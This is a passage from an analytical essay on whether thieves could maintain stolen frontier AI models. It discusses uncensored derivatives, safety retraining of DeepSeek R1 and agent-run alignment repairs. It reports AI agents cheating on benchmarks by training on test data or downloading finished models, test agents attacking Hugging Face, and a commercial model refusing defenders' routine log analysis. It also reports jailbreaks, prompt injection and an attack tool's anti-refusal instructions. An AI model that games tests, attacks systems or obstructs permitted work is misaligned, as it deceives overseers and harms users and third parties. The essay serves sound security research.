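Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and to five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Another AI model judged whether each answer complied, and its judgements matched his in 99.7% of 300 sampled answers. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it shows that the alterations worked as their makers intended, but not how much they would help a criminal.

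This community depends on a few people. The 20 accounts with the most downloads hosted 54% of the repositories and accounted for 85.8% of the downloads. Most of these accounts appeared to belong to individuals or small teams. One account hosted 18.5% of the repositories. Another, whose owner had converted many popular models to run on home computers, had become much less active. LineageOS has a similar weakness, since one volunteer maintains the software for dozens of its phones.

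Releases of altered models also jumped after major new open-weight models came out, and growth slowed when developers published fewer notable ones. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, was the base for 16.6% of the repositories before March 2025 and 32.1% afterward. It replaced Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. People seem to be applying the same alteration to each new model, which takes much less work than maintaining an old one.

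### Derivatives made safer

Some derivatives have been made safer, but no comparable count of them seems to exist. In April 2025, for example, Microsoft published a version of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, that it had trained further to answer politically sensitive questions and produce less harmful content. Safer models are hard to count because they share no label that researchers could search for, and because a company that adds safeguards for its own customers has little reason to publish the result. The gap between the numbers of weakened and safer derivatives is therefore probably smaller than public data suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

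The two groups also overlap. Microsoft removed one kind of refusal from its version and strengthened another. A count based on words such as "uncensored" can include both models that only discuss Chinese politics freely and models that explain how to commit a crime.

Evidence of harm is also incomplete. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For text models, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, and notes that developers cannot see what people ask a model running on a private computer. In NCITE's demonstrations to members of Congress, an altered model gave a plan for an attack and encouraged the user to carry it out. The demonstrations show what such a model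 can produce, but nobody has the usage figures needed to calculate how often it leads to harm.

### The argument that openness improves safety

Supporters of open weights make an argument similar to Raymond's about software. Outsiders can only send requests to a closed model and read its answers. If they have the weights, they can examine how the model works, test it without the developer's permission, repeat one another's experiments and publish any faults they find. With more people looking, more faults should come to light, and no single company should be able to decide which ones matter.

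Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, writes in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". He compares a model to a hammer, which does good or harm depending mainly on who uses it. He also thinks some companies exaggerate the dangers of open models to win regulation that would hurt their competitors. A developer of software that removes models' limits told NPR that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable.

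Ng's main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 by agents that OpenAI was testing. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse records of the attack with a commercial AI service, the model refused on safety grounds, so they used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. They ran it on their own computers, so they did not have to send sensitive records to another company.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders and that a model the user controls can be valuable in an emergency. For upkeep, it matters more whether outsiders find and repair faults in open models, and the incident is not evidence that they do. A company that sells a closed model could also keep safeguards from obstructing defenders by giving security teams a less restricted version.

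There is better evidence that outsiders find faults. The University of Waterloo researchers and their partners could test 21 models because the weights were available. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Outsiders sometimes supply repairs as well. In January 2025 Unsloth, a small company that makes fine-tuning software, found several faults in the files released with Microsoft's open-weight model Phi-4, and Microsoft adopted fixes. These faults were in the settings and text-handling files, where an engineer can see what is wrong, rather than in the weights, and the model still had a maker to accept the repair.

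Developers often release a model's weights but little information about it. In a study of 159,000 Hugging Face models summarised in *When Models Meet Users*, only 14% came with information about their training data and 18% with information about bias. Without this information, outsiders can see that a model behaves badly but have much more trouble finding out why. Casper and colleagues argue that developers also need to be open about their research, methods and evaluations.

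Attackers can examine open weights too. In *Public Safety*, NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, accepts that experiments on open weights help researchers prepare defences against previously unknown attacks. It adds that the same experiments can reveal ways to attack closed models, because open and closed models share some properties. A developer cannot recall an open model when somebody finds a fault, so each person with the old version has to decide whether to replace it.

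## Experiments on repairing a model without its developer

Anyone who has no corrected version to switch to must either put up with a faulty model or repair it. Repairing a model involves four tasks that the developer normally does, and a holder of the weights alone has something to start with on each:

| Task | What a holder of the weights has | What the holder lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fault | The model, for unlimited testing and for study of its inner workings; public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) | Customers' reports and the developer's private tests |
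| Correct it in the weights | Published training methods, public data and the model's own output | The original training data, code and settings |
| Check that nothing else broke | Public benchmarks, and the unaltered original for comparison | The developer's full test suite |
| Run filters and monitoring | Published filter models and complete records of the holder's own use | The developer's filters and its view of misuse across many customers |

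Most of the experiments published in 2025 and 2026 are about correcting known faults. There is much less evidence about finding new ones.

### Finding a fault

Outsiders quickly found faults in R1, an open-weight model from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reported that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe requests. It also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3, another DeepSeek model, which raised the question of whether training R1 in step-by-step reasoning had weakened its safeguards. The researchers also had R1 write jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, which worked on R1 and on two smaller models from other companies. Someone who has a copy of a model can therefore use it to help test its own safeguards.

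Researchers already know to look for harmful answers, but unfamiliar faults are hard to find even for a developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that it had found more severe misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends) than its checks before release had indicated. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules. Thieves running a few copies would have fewer incidents to learn from, although they could read whatever Anthropic published about its own.

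### Correcting the weights

*MAI-DS-R1* is Microsoft's corrected version of R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Microsoft trained R1 further on 110,000 publicly available safety examples and about 350,000 of its own multilingual examples on topics where people had reported bias. R1 generated the reasoning and answers for both sets. Microsoft then compared the result with the original and with R1-1776, a version Perplexity had retrained to answer questions that R1 avoided for political reasons.

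| Microsoft's tests | Original R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Politically blocked questions answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| General knowledge | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Maths problems in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Maths problems in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

Microsoft's correction more than halved the success rate of harmful requests, and none of the abilities Microsoft measured fell by as much as one percentage point. But a fifth of the harmful requests still worked, and the success rate for requests about cybercrime fell only from 51.9% to 38.5%.

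Perplexity's version answered the blocked questions about as often as Microsoft's but lost eight points on the Chinese maths test. Few people would think to check a model's maths after changing its political answers. The rise in successful harmful requests was about 13 out of 320, which could be chance. Microsoft was testing a rival's model, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Huawei and Zhejiang University changed R1 in the opposite direction. Huawei said their version was "nearly 100 percent successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Huawei used 1,000 of its own AI chips, and DeepSeek had no apparent part in the work. These changes show that outsiders can alter a large model's behaviour considerably, though whether a change counts as a repair depends on what they want from the model.

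Other researchers corrected the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1:

- *SafeWork-R1* (2025) applied its safety training to a model with 70 billion weights. The rate of harmful answers on one benchmark fell to 0.5%, and the score on a test of difficult science questions dropped slightly, to 58.1%.
- *RealSafe-R1* (2025) used 15,000 examples that R1 had written under instructions to refuse harmful requests. In one published comparison, the 32-billion-weight original answered a question about ways of executing a person by listing methods that governments have used. The corrected model refused. The paper presents this as an improvement, but a history student might have asked the same question.
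- *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* found that training models directly on R1's safe answers did little for safety. The results became much better after the researchers identified five risky patterns in those answers and dealt with them.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August 2026, reported a broader experiment from an Anthropic fellowship programme. The experiment used five open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights each and covered ten faults, including deception, invented facts, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, devised the corrections. Each correction had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

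The best correction for each fault improved the model's score on the tests the agents were working towards and on a test they had never seen. The same methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The agents were not allowed to train on answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods used the faulty model's own output, selected or adjusted by simple rules. Such methods matter for a stolen frontier model because there may be no stronger model to copy.

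Chen and colleagues accurately described "mitigating" faults, since most of the faults became less common but did not disappear. In a further experiment, the agents spent a week on each of two larger models, trying to correct ten faults at once. An automated auditor rated the models' worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). The average fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for a model with 32 billion weights and from 6.54 to 4.30 for one with 72 billion.

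### Checking that nothing else broke

The agents could not win by damaging the model badly, because Chen and colleagues rejected any correction that clearly lowered its scores for general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, this check would miss a drop of less than about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell after all ten corrections, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the check rules out a collapse but does not prove that abilities are unchanged, and that the corrections may have harmed unmeasured abilities.

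One easy way to make a model look safer is to make it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In the week-long experiment on the 32-billion-weight model, the agents submitted 340 corrected versions that received a score. Of these, 73 failed the checks, 69 of them at least partly for refusing too much. The highest score on the combined safety measure was 48.0 among the rejected versions and 21.6 among those that passed, so a holder who measured only safety would have kept a rejected version.

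Relying on a single test is also misleading. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model reads. The team could see its score on only one benchmark, where its best correction closed 71% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The same correction closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third.

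Public benchmarks are available for all ten faults, so a careful holder could avoid this mistake. To choose them, however, the researchers examined about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand for each candidate benchmark, and they warned that benchmarks need to be selected again as models become more capable.

A holder who keeps the original file can undo a failed repair more easily than a mechanic can. The holder can also put the same questions to the original and the repaired model. This reveals many unintended changes even without the developer's tests, but only those that show up in answers to the questions asked.

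### Whether a correction lasts

Maintaining a model takes a series of corrections, and each has to survive the ones that follow. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Microsoft tested its version of R1 as released, without further training. The week-long experiments are mildly encouraging, because 141 of the 227 scored versions of the 72-billion-weight model improved on all ten faults. But the agents corrected those faults together, while somebody maintaining a model for years would correct faults as they appeared.

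Research on deliberate attacks suggests that corrections to a model are easy to undo. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning can reverse the effects of leading methods of safety training and of *unlearning*, which trains a model to lose a particular body of knowledge. Inventors of more resistant methods often claim that these withstand thousands of training examples, but the best lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

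Even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. For a thief who keeps the only stolen copy, this is a more relevant danger than attacks on the weights, since no one else has access to them. After each new correction, the thief should repeat the tests for all the earlier ones.

Researchers can also edit particular beliefs in a model, for example by replacing correct knowledge of a dangerous procedure with false information. According to Casper and colleagues, such edits often fail to carry over to differently worded questions, can interfere with other changes and can alter related beliefs. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to have a longer-lasting effect when the aim is to remove knowledge of a whole field of science, but the holder of a finished model would have to train a new one to do this.

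Casper and colleagues list sixteen unsolved technical problems. Nine concern the choice of training data, gradual release or tracing where models came from, which are mostly matters for developers and researchers. The other seven are closer to upkeep:

- Three are about changing a model so that the change lasts. They ask how to make unlearning resist tampering, how to edit beliefs with few side effects, and how to stop a model from finding and using dangerous information that it does not already know.
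- Four are about testing altered models. There is no standard set of tests, and researchers do not know which alterations give the worst results, which combinations of attack and defence they can safely skip, or how to test thousands of models cheaply.

Developers publish little that would help. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded models of 2025. They found no mention of training to resist tampering, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone deliberately retrains it to cause harm.

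### Filters and monitoring

Filters matter because training alone rarely makes a model safe enough. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rated the bare model's safety as moderate, comparable to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. With its separate risk control system switched on, it rated the model "superior". DeepSeek was judging its own product, but other developers also rely on filters. Microsoft runs its corrected R1 behind filters by default on its cloud service and advises users to add their own monitoring.

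Filters are probably the easiest part of the developer's work to replace. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published filter models that a holder can download and put in front of any other model. These filters may work less well for a frontier model, whose harmful answers could be too specialised for a filter built for weaker models.

The developer's monitoring is harder to replace. A capable model could search the holder's own usage records for abnormal activity, but it could not find a new form of misuse that had so far appeared only among the developer's customers.

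### A capable model as maintenance labour

The strongest argument that a thief could maintain a stolen model is that the model can do the work itself. Orphaned programs usually fail because too few people have the skill and time to maintain them, as happened with Ingress NGINX. A frontier model can read research papers, write training code and run experiments all day, so its holder may need far fewer human experts than the maintainers of other orphaned technologies do.

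Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence for this argument. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, with five working in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model, saw the score and tried again. Each cost about $4 an hour to run.

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The participants were paid $150 an hour and had up to eight hours for each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human participants closed 20%.

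This comparison favours the agents because they could see their results and improve their methods, while the human researchers had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so part of it is luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their volunteers. They see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

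An earlier system from Anthropic's fellowship programme provides similar evidence. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. They published its code, so a thief could use it too.

Agents do worse when they have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional money for computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a major conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

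The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but they dropped the most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and used less than half of their budget for running the model. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the approach. A second system, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

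Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them stricter. Still, the automated reviews found many of the same weaknesses, and Kirgis and colleagues describe the rejections as unambiguous.

The two studies are compatible because they set different kinds of task. Chen and colleagues told the agents which fault to correct and measured each attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues asked the agents to decide what would count as an answer. Correcting a known fault in a stolen model resembles the first task, and working out why the model sometimes behaves strangely resembles the second. AI labour should therefore help a thief most with correcting known faults and least with discovering new ones, since an agent that gives up on an idea after one small test could easily conclude that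 a model has no fault.

Other tests of automated training show progress, but they also depend on a scoring system supplied in advance. *PostTrainBench* (2026) asks agents to turn a small, raw language model into a useful one in ten hours on one processor. The best agent averaged 23.2%, while the versions trained by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% on one of the test's models, whose official version scored 44.8%, and it beat the official version at using software tools. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), the test supplies the model, the goal, the scoring system and the computing budget.

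Some agents in *PostTrainBench* cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of training one. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, mostly by agents that reran the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, partly because other copies of Claude checked the code and the agents couldn't access the test data. A thief without such controls might believe a model had been repaired when it hadn't.

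A thief who used the stolen model to repair itself would face a further problem, because a model that tends to deceive is a poor judge of whether its own deception is gone. Chen and colleagues did not have a finished model repair itself, so their results do not show how serious this problem is. Using a different model as the judge would help if it did not share the fault.

### From small models to frontier models

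The experiments on small models are a reasonable guide to whether training can correct a familiar fault. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over to models several times as large, and Microsoft changed a model with 671 billion weights. Size alone therefore does not seem to prevent correction, although larger models need more computing. Each week-long experiment used twelve agents with eight processors each, or about 16,000 processor-hours, on models with at most 72 billion weights.

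Chen and colleagues also tested a model near the frontier. They gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to agents based on Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model. The early version had some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic gives a finished product. In about 60 hours, the agents tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

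This is the most important result for a thief, because it suggests that a holder could replace much of a developer's final safety training quickly and with little data. It is weaker evidence about upkeep, because the agents were finishing a model that still lacked most of its safety training, so there may have been obvious improvements left to make. A thief would more likely take a finished model, whose remaining faults are those the developer's methods had failed to remove.

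The faults may also differ. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when a model works on its own for days, so testing each correction could take days too. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. At one test a week, a team would need years to try that many.

### What the experiments leave out

All these experiments gave the repairer help that a thief might lack. In the small-model study, people chose the faults, checked the benchmarks and hid some test data from the agents. In the Opus 4.8 study, the researchers worked with Anthropic's own unfinished model. The audit tool, Petri, is open source, so a thief could use it, but running it well on a frontier model would take skill and computing power.

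Microsoft's position was closer to a thief's, because it had not made R1. But DeepSeek had published the model with a long technical paper, and Microsoft could work openly with its own staff and computers. None of these experiments shows whether a small group could do the same in secret, without a description of the model's design and training.

The experiments were also short. The longest runs by Chen and colleagues lasted a week, while LineageOS volunteers have maintained some phones for years. A more realistic test would give outsiders only the weights of a retired frontier model, let them maintain it for a year, and have the developer score each version on its private tests. No developer appears to have published such an experiment.

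## Whether stolen frontier models meet the conditions

Without a trial of that kind, researchers can only infer from other evidence how well a thief would maintain a frontier model. The seven conditions for good upkeep can at least organise that inference. How many of them a stolen model meets depends mostly on who holds it. A state with its own AI laboratory is in a very different position from a criminal group, or from the public after a leak.

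### Who would take the weights, and for how long

RAND sorted attackers by the resources they can put into one operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused its categories. A leading criminal group might have ten experienced security professionals, several months and up to $1 million. A state's highest-priority operation might have 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. These are resources for stealing a model, and maintaining one takes different skills. But a government that can pay for the larger operation can probably pay for an AI laboratory too.

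*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, estimates that frontier companies' defences are roughly good enough that they should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, but not states. If that is right, a state is the most likely thief. Criminals might still buy a copy of the weights or find an insider to help, and the public would get them if somebody posted them online, as happened with LLaMA.

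A holder will maintain a model only while it is useful, so the motive for the theft matters. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, doubts that a thief could earn much by selling access to the public, since the developer has more hardware and could charge less. He thinks another state might pay over $100 million for a copy, but he is unsure because open-weight models may be only a few months behind. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model, if it can speed up the thief's own AI research. Thieves might also want to remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons work.

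None of these motives clearly requires years of upkeep. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, matching GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, would cost about $5 million two years later. A thief therefore has less reason each year to maintain an old model, unless it can do something that newer, cheaper ones cannot.

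Criminals can also use a model that somebody else maintains, which is easier. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests, mostly attempts to find usable models, log in with stolen keys or read configuration files. One group sent the decoy its full instructions for an automated attack tool, expecting a real model to carry them out. Victims of such hijacking pay for the computing and keep the model working. This one decoy shows that there is demand for hijacked models, but it cannot show how common the practice is.

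### The conditions compared

The table's three columns on stolen models are inferences. The other three summarise how volunteers, firms and owners have kept phones, an office suite and old aircraft working.

| Condition | State with its own AI laboratory | Criminal group | Public after a leak | LineageOS | LibreOffice | Historic aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working materials | Partly: weights and hardware, but not the original data | Partly: weights, but probably little hardware | Partly: anyone can copy the weights, few can run them | Partly: open code, frozen blobs | Yes: full source code | Partly: workshops can make parts, but drawings are often missing |
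| Live upstream | Partly: new public methods, no corrected weights | Partly: the same, and switching is easier | Partly: open releases replace the model, not repair it | Yes: Google still repairs Android | No: its developers do their own repairs | Partly: some parts makers remain |
| Enough able users | Yes: its own researchers | Doubtful: security skills, not AI research | Probably, but fewer for a very large model | Partly: many phones have one maintainer | Yes: 171 contributors to one release | Partly: experts are getting harder to find |
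| Open cooperation | No: the theft is secret | No: members fear arrest | Partly: open forums, but legal risk | Yes: public code and discussion | Yes: public project with a foundation | Partly: some types have owners' groups |
| Testable repairs | Partly: good tests, but not the developer's | Partly: members see only whether their own tasks work | Partly: shared public tests | Partly: faults in use are easier to see than security holes | Yes: anyone can try a faulty document again | Partly: inspections find cracks if mechanics do them well |
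| Maintainers bear the cost of failure | Partly: they need right answers, but others suffer misuse | Little: victims bear most of it | Partly: users suffer errors, strangers suffer misuse | Partly: volunteers choose phones they like | Yes: firms sell services based on it | Mostly: pilots share the risk |
| Outside check | No: outsiders may not know of the model | No | Partly: anyone can test it, nobody can withdraw it | Partly: project rules, no regulator | Yes: outside researchers report flaws | Yes: regulators, though some inspected poorly |

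A state does best on staff and hardware and worst on openness. The public does the opposite, and a criminal group does badly on nearly everything. Adding up the cells would be misleading because the conditions are not equally important. LibreOffice did well without an upstream, while Ingress NGINX had openness and an outside check but still found no new maintainers.

### Weights, source code and binary blobs

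Weights resemble source code in some ways and a binary blob in others, so it is hard to say whether a weight file counts as working materials.

| | Source code | Binary blob | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it? | Yes | Barely | No |
| How can an outsider change it? | Edit the faulty lines | Usually replace the whole file | Train it further |
| How can an outsider find the cause of a fault? | Trace it through the code | Slow reverse engineering | Mostly by testing behaviour |
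| How can others check a repair? | Read the change and test it | Test it | Test it |

The Open Source Initiative holds that weights alone do not make a model open source. People who want to modify a system need the form in which its makers would prefer to change it, and weights come without the training process, the code or full details of the data. One participant in *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*, a thread on the organisation's forum, compared weights to a compiled program whose author withholds the source code. In a poll there, 13 of 15 respondents said that someone modifying a model would prefer the training data to the weights. The poll is too small to show much about what practitioners in general think.

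The way people modify models supports the other side. Almost everyone who alters a large model starts from its weights, because retraining from scratch to change one behavior would cost about as much as building the model did. Microsoft, for example, started from R1's weights to correct it.

I think the disagreement comes from people having different repairs in mind.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, which is the practical way to stop it flattering its users. For removing a whole field of dangerous knowledge, leaving the material out of the training data seems to work better than further training, but only someone with that data can do it. Weights are therefore more like source code when the correction is shallow and more like a binary blob when it is deep.

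LineageOS volunteers can repair nearly everything around a phone's blobs. A model has much less around it: settings files, the program that runs it, and the code that turns a conversation into the exact format the model learned in training. Mistakes in these readable parts can still spoil the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its Kimi models, wrote a test for firms that host them. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives the reason: "Weights are open. The knowledge to run them correctly must be too." A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which a serious thief could afford. The test itself is harder to get, since it contains the maker's knowledge of how the model should behave.

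vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts how an engineer used an earlier Moonshot test to find out why Kimi K2 was not using external tools properly on vLLM, a free program for running models. The fixes went into the formatting files published with the model. A thief could do the same detective work, but without the maker's test or a maker to ask.

The weight file contains some clues to the model's architecture. According to *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a forum discussion, it would at least list the blocks of numbers and their sizes, and probably their names. A badly wrong guess about the architecture would produce obvious nonsense, but a slightly wrong one might only make the model a little worse. The thief could check for this by comparing a released model's scores with those the developer published, but there may be no published scores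 for an unreleased model.

### Open-weight releases as an upstream

Nobody can copy a correction from one set of weights to another, so open-weight models can't supply ready-made fixes for a stolen closed model. The thief would have to make their own, much as the Apache OpenOffice developers had to write their own versions of LibreOffice's repairs.

Open releases still help in other ways, since their makers publish training methods, filters and tests that work on many models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter saying that open models allow people to find and repair vulnerabilities. A thief could read any of this work that was made public.

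An open model can also replace the stolen one. According to CBS News, Moonshot says its Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot was rating its own product, but if the claim is roughly right, a criminal group would have little reason to repair a stolen model for long when it could download a newer one legally. Hobbyists made that choice when they replaced the leaked LLaMA with Llama 2.

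A stolen model could have a true upstream in two situations. If the developer built it on a public model, as Mistral built its leaked model on Llama 2, the thief could start again from the public model's next version. The thief could also steal the developer's next version, which would make the developer an unwilling upstream. Banerjee suspects that companies would tighten security after a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance, but he would not be surprised if there were many chances.

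The models most worth stealing are the hardest to replace. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that companies keep internal versions without safeguards and versions with extra ability in fields such as hacking. These models might have no open equivalent, and a stolen copy would come with few safeguards to maintain.

### What secrecy costs

Hiding a theft costs the thief in at least three ways.

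**Bug reports.** Developers learn about faults from a very large number of users. According to CBS News, Anthropic said it had banned accounts that misused Claude, including in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A state laboratory with a few hundred users would see far fewer faults.

More users would help, but each one who knows about the theft could reveal it. Suppose each has a 0.001 probability of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. If N people know, the chance that the secret lasts the year is 0.999^N, or about 90% with 100 people, 37% with 1,000 and 5% with 3,000. The earlier model of volunteering works the same way, so adding users raises both the chance that somebody offers to help and the chance that somebody talks. The value 0.001 is only an illustration, and a state can lower the actual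 probability by vetting its staff or by not telling them where the model came from.

Banerjee describes another way that using a stolen model could expose the thief. A developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into any service it suspected of running a stolen copy. A state that offered a stolen model to the public would risk a diplomatic dispute, so it has a reason to keep the model private and go without the public's bug reports.

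A state with its own AI laboratory already has staff to maintain a stolen model, which is its main advantage over a criminal group. A criminal group would have to recruit AI researchers who could earn a good living legally, and it could not advertise the jobs. AI agents might do some of the work, though mainly fixing faults that people have already found.

Secrecy also slows work inside an organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a developer trying to keep its methods from the most capable states would have to stop staff from working across its most sensitive projects, taking that work home or travelling freely. Some staff might have to live on site. The researchers expect this to be especially hard in AI, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. They were writing about developers, but a state hiding a theft would probably face some of the same difficulties.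 It also could not ask independent experts to review its repairs, which is how outsiders found flaws in VeraCrypt that its developer had missed.

Some developers have accepted weaker security to avoid such burdens. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, published in The Indian Express, cites five people who said that anybody at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. A former OpenAI researcher wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security". If companies in a race find secrecy so burdensome, a thief's laboratory probably would too.

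After a leak, the public doesn't need to hide the model's existence, but it has a milder version of the same problem. The firms and universities with servers big enough to run a frontier model have the most to lose by using stolen property, so they might be the least willing to maintain it.

### Who suffers when upkeep fails

Pilots have a reason to maintain their aircraft because they may die if they don't. The holder of a stolen model may have a similar reason to take care, depending on the kind of fault.

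Some faults hurt the holder directly. If a model invents facts, flatters its users or deceives them, a state that relies on it for research or military planning will make worse decisions. A model that follows instructions hidden in a document could leak the holder's secrets to an enemy. Holders have good reason to repair these faults, if they notice them.

Other faults, such as explaining how to make a weapon, hurt only outsiders, and a thief may not count them as faults. The attack tool that Symantec captured came with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing, so its operators regarded refusal as the defect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to release models safely. Even developers don't always respond to those pressures.

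Other faults would hurt someone else first, even though the holder would want them repaired. A stolen model running as an agent could attack another company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a holder who wanted to stay hidden would be slow to warn the victim.

### The case that capable thieves would cope

Writers on AI security generally assume that a competent thief could use a stolen model. RAND calls abusing one "eminently feasible", and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, takes the same view. Neither addresses maintaining a stolen model for years, so the rest of the case is inference.

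There is strong reason to infer that a state with a good laboratory could maintain a stolen model. Its staff already train, test and correct their own models, so the work would be familiar. Volunteers rescued CyanogenMod quickly for a similar reason, although they already knew its code. Microsoft and Huawei each altered a model with 671 billion weights that another company had made. The stolen model could also do some of its own maintenance.

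Thieves might also obtain the developer's know-how. The Indian Express reports that US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He had allegedly been in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge is unproven and concerns an alleged recording, not model weights.

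The case that stolen models meet the conditions is weaker on cost and time. Ord points out that a thief still has to pay to run the model, and that running it as widely as leading developers' customers do would cost more than training it did. At RAND's price of half a US cent per thousand tokens, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for nearly 16 trillion tokens. If newer models need 100 times as many tokens for each task, the same money would pay for a hundredth as many tasks. A state could afford this for selected work, but a criminal group would reach the limit of its budget much sooner.

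As for time, there is no evidence of anyone maintaining another company's large model in secret, or for several years.

### The case that the know-how stays behind

Banerjee expects stolen weights to reveal a model's architecture and little else about how the developer made it. Moonshot's test for hosting firms suggests that even lawful users can run a model badly without help from its maker. Neither claims that a stolen model would decay, but their work could support a serious argument for orphan failure.

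A thief lacks most of the users, private tests and staff knowledge that help a developer find new faults. The stolen model would also become outdated, because its knowledge stops at the date of its training data, the software it writes code for changes, and attackers invent new ways to trick it. The developer keeps up with these changes in later versions. The stolen copy would still run, as TrueCrypt did, but its unrepaired faults would accumulate.

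This argument fits the repair test well, because the thief would probably wait longer than the developer's customers for many corrections. It fits the first test badly, because unchanged weights, run in the same way, are as capable as they were on the day of the theft. Falling behind newer models is a reason to replace them, but it doesn't make them unreliable at what they could already do. A holder can also connect the model to a search engine to supply newer facts.

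The argument is strongest for a criminal group. A state laboratory could build its own tests and user base, and its staff would know many of the same techniques. No study seems to have followed one unchanged frontier model for several years and measured how its reliability changes as the world around it changes.

### The case for selective upkeep

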